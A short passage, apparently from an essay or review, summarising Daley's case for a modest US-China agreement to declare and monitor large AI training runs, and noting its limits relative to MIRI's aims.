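Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs but could still carry them out. A state would have less reason to hide a run it could conduct openly, so the threshold could be high enough for inspectors to enforce with some confidence. Daley thinks this agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. The agreement would give each government warning of the other's progress, but it would leave both free to build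 the models that MIRI wants to prevent.
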